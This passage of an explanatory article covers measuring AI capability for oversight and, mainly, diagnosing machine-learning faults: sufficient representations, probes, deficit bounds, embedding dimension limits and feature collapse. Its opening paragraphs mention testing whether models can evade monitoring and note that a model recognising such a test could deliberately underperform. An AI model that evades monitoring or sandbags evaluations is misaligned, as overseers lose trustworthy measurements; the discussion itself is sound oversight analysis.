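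Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because each uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. If one company's tokenizer produces 20% fewer tokens for the same text, its loss per token is 25% higher for equally good predictions, for example 0.95 instead of 0.76. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create such a dataset.

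They support the proposal despite its flaws because they think auditors would probably notice the worst gaming and companies could improve the standard over time. But they warn that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could advance very quickly if the limit were lifted.

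Kaplan would also track capability once all training is finished, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. These measurements would cover much of what loss misses, but they are proxies too. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where a 15-point difference needn't mean the same thing at different levels. The claim that o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 depends only on their order, so this matters little for that claim, but it would matter for deciding how large a jump in capability to allow. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring measures something closer to the danger, though a model that recognised the test could deliberately do badly on it.

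## Testing whether the representation carries the target

Suppose a film service stops counting clicks and asks viewers which films they enjoyed. The signal is now good, but the recommendations are still poor. The representation may have lost something that affects enjoyment. The *decoder*, which turns the representation into a score, may be using it poorly. The service may also have too little data, or its training may have stalled. These faults need different repairs, but the final score doesn't show which one is present.

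### Sufficient representations

A representation Z of an input X is *sufficient* for a target Y if

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the raw input still reveals about the target to someone who already knows the representation. Because the system computes Z from X, it equals

$$H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where H is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. In Ana's case, knowing the film leaves no uncertainty about whether she will like it. Knowing only its genre leaves a 20% chance, which has an entropy of about 0.50 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The genre label therefore misses 0.50 nats, which is everything the film could have revealed.

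Many systems don't need this much. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) defines a weaker condition for a system with one known job. A representation is *Bayes-sufficient* for a given loss if some decoder can use it to make an optimal decision for almost every input.

Suppose a viewer has a 55% chance of liking one film and a 95% chance of liking another. If the service only has to predict "like" or "dislike", and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it should predict "like" for both, so the representation can merge the two films. But if the service can show her only one, merging them forces it to pick at random, which lowers the chance that she likes its choice from 95% to 75%.

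| Loss | What the representation must preserve |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong classes | The most likely class |
| Squared error | The average value of the target |
| Brier score, for a yes-or-no target | The probability of "yes" |
| Log loss | The probability of every class |

For log loss, the weaker condition is the same as full sufficiency. Classification accuracy is therefore the wrong test for a representation that an engineer will use to rank films.

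### What trained networks keep

Sevetlidis tested these ideas on an artificial problem with known answers. Each input has a sign, plus or minus, and a level from 1 to 5. When the sign is plus, the probability of "yes" is 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95%, depending on the level. When it is minus, the probabilities are 45%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 5%.

| Representation | Best possible accuracy | Lowest possible log loss |
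|---|---|---|
| Sign | 75% | 0.5623 |
| Sign and level | 75% | 0.5038 |
| Sign, level and an irrelevant label with seven values | 75% | 0.5038 |

The sign alone is sufficient for classification but not for predicting probabilities. The gap in log loss, 0.0585 nats, equals the conditional mutual information that the sign leaves out.

The irrelevant label does no harm in principle, but with 10,000 training examples it raised the decoders' log loss from 0.5043 to 0.5073, because they had to estimate 70 probabilities instead of 10. More examples would shrink that difference.

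Sevetlidis then trained neural networks on noisy inputs in which the sign was easy to detect and the level was harder. Some networks learned to predict the class and others the probability, and each had either a narrow or a wide internal representation. After this training, Sevetlidis froze each representation and trained a separate model, called a *probe*, to predict a chosen quantity from the representation alone.

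| What the network learned to predict | Width | Probe accuracy, sign | Probe accuracy, which of the ten probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Narrow | 100% | 21% |
| Class | Wide | 100% | 37% |
| Probability | Narrow | 99.9% | 48% |
| Probability | Wide | 100% | 58% |
| Nothing (random weights) | Wide | 86% | 32% |

Knowing the sign and guessing the level would give 20% accuracy, so the probe found almost nothing beyond the sign in the narrow class network. It found more in a network with random weights. Training on a coarse task can therefore remove detail that an untrained network would have passed on.

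The same thing happened, less sharply, with real photographs of 277 species in 40 families, selected from iNaturalist, a collection of nature observations. Sevetlidis took a network pretrained on a general image collection, trained copies of it to name either the family or the species, and then used linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the features.

| Representation | Family probe | Species probe |
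|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained on families, 64 features | 82.3% | 31.5% |
| Trained on families, 512 features | 78.9% | 42.9% |
| Trained on species, 64 features | 76.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained on species, 512 features | 78.1% | 54.2% |

Training the network to name families made species harder to identify from its representation, especially when the representation was narrow. That network would be a worse starting point for identifying species than the original.

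### What a probe shows

A successful probe shows that the representation contains the information and that a probe of that kind can read it. It doesn't show that the system uses the information. It also doesn't show that the representation is sufficient, since it may have lost other information.

A probe with many adjustable weights can also memorise its training cases. A common check is to shuffle the labels and train it again. In the iNaturalist experiment, probes trained on shuffled species labels were right 0.2% to 0.4% of the time, about as often as a random guess among 277 species. The scores of probes trained on the real labels therefore reflected something in the images.

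A failed probe is harder to interpret. The representation may have lost the information, or the probe may have failed to extract it because the probe was too simple, had too few examples or trained badly. The iNaturalist results include a mild case of the second problem. On the wide representation trained on species, the family probe was right 78.1% of the time. When Sevetlidis added up the species probe's probabilities by family, accuracy rose to 81.4%. Both figures come from the same representation, so the family probe had missed information that was there.

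Carla's taste is an extreme case. Genre and language together determine it, but a linear probe would fail to predict it, just as the additive model did. An engineer might then wrongly conclude that the code had lost the information about her taste.

Probe scores also need something to compare them with. In the artificial experiment, a probe on the best network identified the right probability 58% of the time. Because the inputs were noisy, that could be close to the highest accuracy possible from the raw input, or far below it.

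### How much of the error comes from the representation

Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, make that comparison part of the test. Let r be the system's current loss, R_Z the lowest loss that any decoder could achieve from the frozen representation, and R_X the lowest that any model could achieve from the raw input. The avoidable loss then splits into two parts:

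$$r - R_X = \underbrace{(r - R_Z)}_{\text{decoder under-use}} + \underbrace{(R_Z - R_X)}_{\text{representation deficit}}$$

Nobody can observe R_Z or R_X directly, but it is possible to bracket them. Any trained model provides an upper limit, because the best model can't be worse than one that already exists. A lower limit, or floor, takes a proof that no model in the class can do better. If U marks the upper limits and L the floors, then

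$$\max(0,\; L_Z - U_X) \;\le\; \text{deficit} \;\le\; U_Z - L_X$$

Suppose a film service has a loss of 0.60 and its engineers establish the following limits.

| | Floor | Best model found |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders on the frozen representation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Models on the raw input | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The deficit is at least 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 and at most 0.52 − 0.30 = 0.22. Under-use by the decoder accounts for another 0.08 to 0.10. The representation therefore accounts for 60% to 73% of the avoidable loss, so the engineers should work on it first.

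The difference between the two trained models' losses, 0.17 here, doesn't bound the deficit in either direction, because someone might still find a better decoder or a better model of the raw input. Bounding the deficit also requires the floors. If the only known floors were zero, the deficit could be anywhere from 0 to 0.52.

Proving that a deficit exists takes less work than measuring it. The engineers need a floor for the decoder and one good model of the raw input, but no floor for the raw input. Floors are fairly easy to obtain for linear decoders, since standard optimisation methods can show how close a solution is to the best one. But a deficit found with a linear decoder includes anything that only a non-linear decoder could read.

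With log loss and no restriction on the decoders or models, the deficit is the conditional mutual information from the definition of sufficiency. Yeganegi and colleagues use this to limit the harm to other decisions about the same target. If the deficit is at most Γ nats and the cost of a decision is always between 0 and B, the lost information raises the average cost of the best decisions by at most

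$$B\sqrt{\Gamma/2}$$

A deficit of 0.02 nats can therefore add at most 10 percentage points to the error rate of a yes-or-no decision. This limit can be very loose. It is 17 points for the representation that keeps only the sign, even though that representation loses no accuracy.

All these losses should be measured on new cases. A linear decoder with 4,096 features can usually fit any labels, even random ones, perfectly on 4,000 training cases, so almost any representation of that size would look sufficient on the training data.

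### Too few dimensions

A representation can also have too few dimensions to carry the target. Vector search engines score a document by multiplying its vector and the query's entry by entry and adding the results. Weller and colleagues represent the correct answers as a grid with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. A grid of scores made from d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d. The *sign rank* of the correct grid is the smallest rank of any grid of scores with the same pattern of signs. Weller and colleagues prove that the smallest dimension that can rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones for every query is either the sign rank or one less. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any fixed dimension there are search tasks that no training can solve.

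"On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval" estimates how many documents a search system can hold before its vectors have too few dimensions to return every correct answer. The experiment used no language. Each query and document had its own vector, which an optimiser adjusted directly on the test answers, so only the number of dimensions could cause a failure. Every pair of documents was the correct answer to some query. The researchers added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every answer right, then fitted a curve to these breaking points and extended it to larger dimensions. The curve puts the limit at about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

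The test doesn't isolate dimension as well as it seems to. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* points to older results which show that if each query has k relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. For pairs, five dimensions are always enough. A simple construction shows why. Number the documents, give document t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴), and let its score for the query whose answers are documents a and b be

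$$\tfrac12 - (t-a)^2(t-b)^2$$

Documents a and b score ½, and all others score −½ or less. Multiplying out the brackets gives a weighted sum of 1, t, t², t³ and t⁴. The five weights depend only on a and b, and they form the query's vector.

When the free vectors failed in more than five dimensions, the cause was therefore the optimiser or the precision of its arithmetic. Solutions in so few dimensions tolerate very little error. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the paper's guaranteed margin for 46 documents in five dimensions is about one part in 100 million, too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers. The loss function also matters. In the paper's experiments, the sigmoid loss solved the task in far fewer dimensions than the loss Weller and colleagues used.

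I would therefore read the curve as a rough guide to what one training method can achieve. If free vectors succeed, the dimension is large enough, but it may be large enough even if they fail.

### Failures on LIMIT

Weller and colleagues' LIMIT dataset has 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries, each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. A smaller version keeps only the 46 documents that are correct for some query. Vectors optimized directly against the correct answers, instead of computed from text, solved this version with 12 dimensions. The best embedding model had at least 1,024 dimensions but put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two, so a lack of dimensions can't explain its errors.

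Missing information can't explain the embedding models' low scores either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 documents at once. Training an embedding model on similar queries only raised the share of correct documents it ranked in its top ten from near zero to at most 2.8%. The same model could learn the test queries when trained on them directly, so the problem was generalizing to new queries.

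Wikum and colleagues found the same pattern on BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions that often share few keywords with their answers. Two fine-tuned models retrieved 96% and 98% of the correct documents for questions they had trained on, but 15% and 25% for new ones.

Their other result, that ideal query vectors exist for nearly every dataset, is weaker evidence than it looks, because random document vectors would pass the same test on LIMIT. Suppose each of the 50,000 documents gets a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions, and the query vector is the sum of the two correct documents' vectors. Those two documents score about 1, and the highest other score is typically about 0.2. The ideal query vector exists even though the document vectors contain nothing about the text. The test rules out dimension as the cause, but it doesn't show that the vectors contain the right information.

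Most text encoders seem to have more dimensions than they need. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) cites experiments on six encoders and 26 tasks in which removing a random half of the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%. Performance fell quickly only after about 90% had been removed.

### Features that training throws away

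A large representation can still lack a feature if keeping it didn't help with the training task. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as slides of colon tissue. The features that identify an image as a tissue slide don't help to distinguish one tissue from another, because every training image has them. The paper proves that a network that compresses its input as far as its task allows will discard these features completely. The proof assumes that these features are statistically independent of the ones that distinguish the classes. Real networks also compress less than this, so they may keep some of the domain features.

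The loss matters when such a network receives a foreign image, such as a chest X-ray or a handwritten digit, and should recognise that it doesn't belong. Yang and colleagues set the detector to get 95% of one kind of image right and report its error rate on the other kind. A network trained to classify colon tissue, using its own confidence to detect foreign images, averaged an error rate of 53.0% across eight foreign datasets.

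Much of that error came from the decoder. When Yang and colleagues measured how far an image's features were from those of the training images, the same network's error fell to 12.5%. The features contained a good deal of information about the domain that the network's confidence score didn't use.

A fairer test of the theory keeps the detection method fixed and changes only the representation. One such test used a nearest-neighbour detector on DINOv2, a network trained on very varied images, before and after it was fine-tuned on a single domain.

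| DINOv2 features | Error, images from other domains | Error, new classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Original features first, then fine-tuned ones | 3.2% | 65.2% |

Fine-tuning made the network better at detecting unfamiliar classes within its domain but much worse at detecting images from outside it. Using both sets of features in turn kept most of both abilities. These results are averages over ten training datasets.

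A film service whose catalogue was entirely in Spanish could have the same problem. Its representation could omit language and still pass every test on the old catalogue. When the service added Korean films, it would give Ana poor recommendations, even though its inputs had always included each film's language. A probe trained on the old catalogue couldn't detect the omission, because every film in it was in Spanish. Engineers have to test the representation on cases outside the training data, where the feature varies.

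### Damaging the information in steps

Another way to test whether a system depends on some information is to destroy that information gradually. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulations of methods for choosing a patient's dose. A hidden factor, such as the severity of an illness, affects both the doses patients received in the past and how they fared. The methods have no access to this factor and must correct for it using two sets of proxies.

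At each step the researchers widened the middle range of hidden-factor values over which the factor had no effect on the proxies, and they added more random noise. They did not change the rules for doses and outcomes. The table gives results for the KPV method and for a version that prioritizes estimating the response accurately near the dose it would recommend. Regret is the average shortfall from the best dose's outcome.

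| Damage level | Regret, KPV | Regret, weighted KPV | Error over all doses, KPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.29 | 3.30 | 3.98 |
| 0.25 | 4.33 | 3.32 | 4.15 |
| 0.50 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 4.28 |
| 0.75 | 5.11 | 4.44 | 4.43 |
| 0.90 | 5.87 | 4.89 | 4.50 |

KPV's regret rose by 37% while its error over all doses rose by only 13%, so someone who tracked only overall accuracy would have underestimated the harm to decisions. The weighted version did better than the ordinary one at every level of damage, but with badly damaged proxies it did worse than the ordinary version did with intact ones. Garriga and colleagues conclude that weighting can make better use of the information left in the proxies but can't recover information they have lost.

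The results come from five runs, and not every method got steadily worse as damage increased. The regret of one neural method, DFPV, rose from 5.83 to 8.83 at a damage level of 0.50, then fell to 7.89 at 0.90. Testing several damage levels is therefore worthwhile.

A film service could run this test by shuffling the language labels of a growing share q of its films. If it recommends films labelled Spanish, Ana will like a share 1 − 0.8q of them, which falls from 100% to 20% as q rises from 0 to 1. If it ignores the labels, that share will stay constant. But a constant share doesn't show that the service lacks the language information, because it may be getting it from something else, such as the names of the actors.

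The test shows what the finished system relies on, unless the engineers retrain the system at each level, in which case it shows what the system can't replace from other sources. Neither version can reveal a feature that was missing from the start.

### Data and optimisation

Comparing performance on training cases and new cases helps to separate the remaining faults. The models on BRIGHT fitted their training questions almost perfectly, so optimisation had succeeded and the problem was generalisation. More data might help with that, and so might a different design, such as using several vectors per text, which worked on LIMIT.

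If a system does badly even on its training cases, either it can't express a good rule or training didn't find one. Yeganegi and colleagues offer a simple way to prove that training fell short, which is to find different weights for the same network that give a lower loss on the same data. Failing to find such weights proves much less, because they may still exist.

They also construct a network with two hidden units, one of which never activates on any training example. Ordinary training can't change this, because the unit's gradient is always zero. Refitting the last layer keeps lowering the loss, but never below a fixed positive level, even though other weights would fit the data perfectly. A test of the frozen representation would correctly detect a deficit, but the cause is failed optimisation, and restarting from different weights might fix it without any new features.

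### Replacing one stage at a time

These tests can be run in order by replacing each stage's output with the correct output and checking whether performance recovers, using a gold sample to measure the target throughout. Each replacement should stay in place during the next step, because a fault in one stage can hide the effect of fixing another.

1. Replace the labels. Train the system on measured satisfaction, and compare it with a copy trained on the proxy signal for the same cases, so that both have the same amount of data. If the first copy does well and the second doesn't, the signal was at fault. If both do badly, there is a problem further along.
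2. Replace the features. Give the decoder the facts that determine the target, such as each film's language. If the system now succeeds, its decoder and training can handle the task once the facts are explicit. Then train a strong model on the raw log. If it also predicts well, the information was there all along and the system either dropped it or couldn't extract it. If it doesn't, the log may lack the information, and the service should consider recording something new.
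3. Replace the decoder. Return to the original representation, freeze it and fit the best decoder available, then bracket the deficit. If the loss falls almost to the best level achieved from the raw input, the old decoder was at fault. If a floor shows that no decoder can get close, the representation is at fault, at least for decoders of that kind.
4. If the system fails even with the right facts, write down a rule that is known to work and try to set the decoder's weights to it. If no weights can express the rule, as with Carla's taste and an additive model, the hypothesis class is too small. If they can, and the rule has a lower training loss than the weights that training found, the optimiser failed. If its training loss is no lower, the training data don't favour the right rule over the wrong one, and the service needs more data or a learner with better built-in assumptions.

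Once the system works, undoing the replacements one at a time shows which ones it needs. For example, if posters don't show the language, removing either the satisfaction data or the language labels makes Ana's recommendations worse, so the service needs both.
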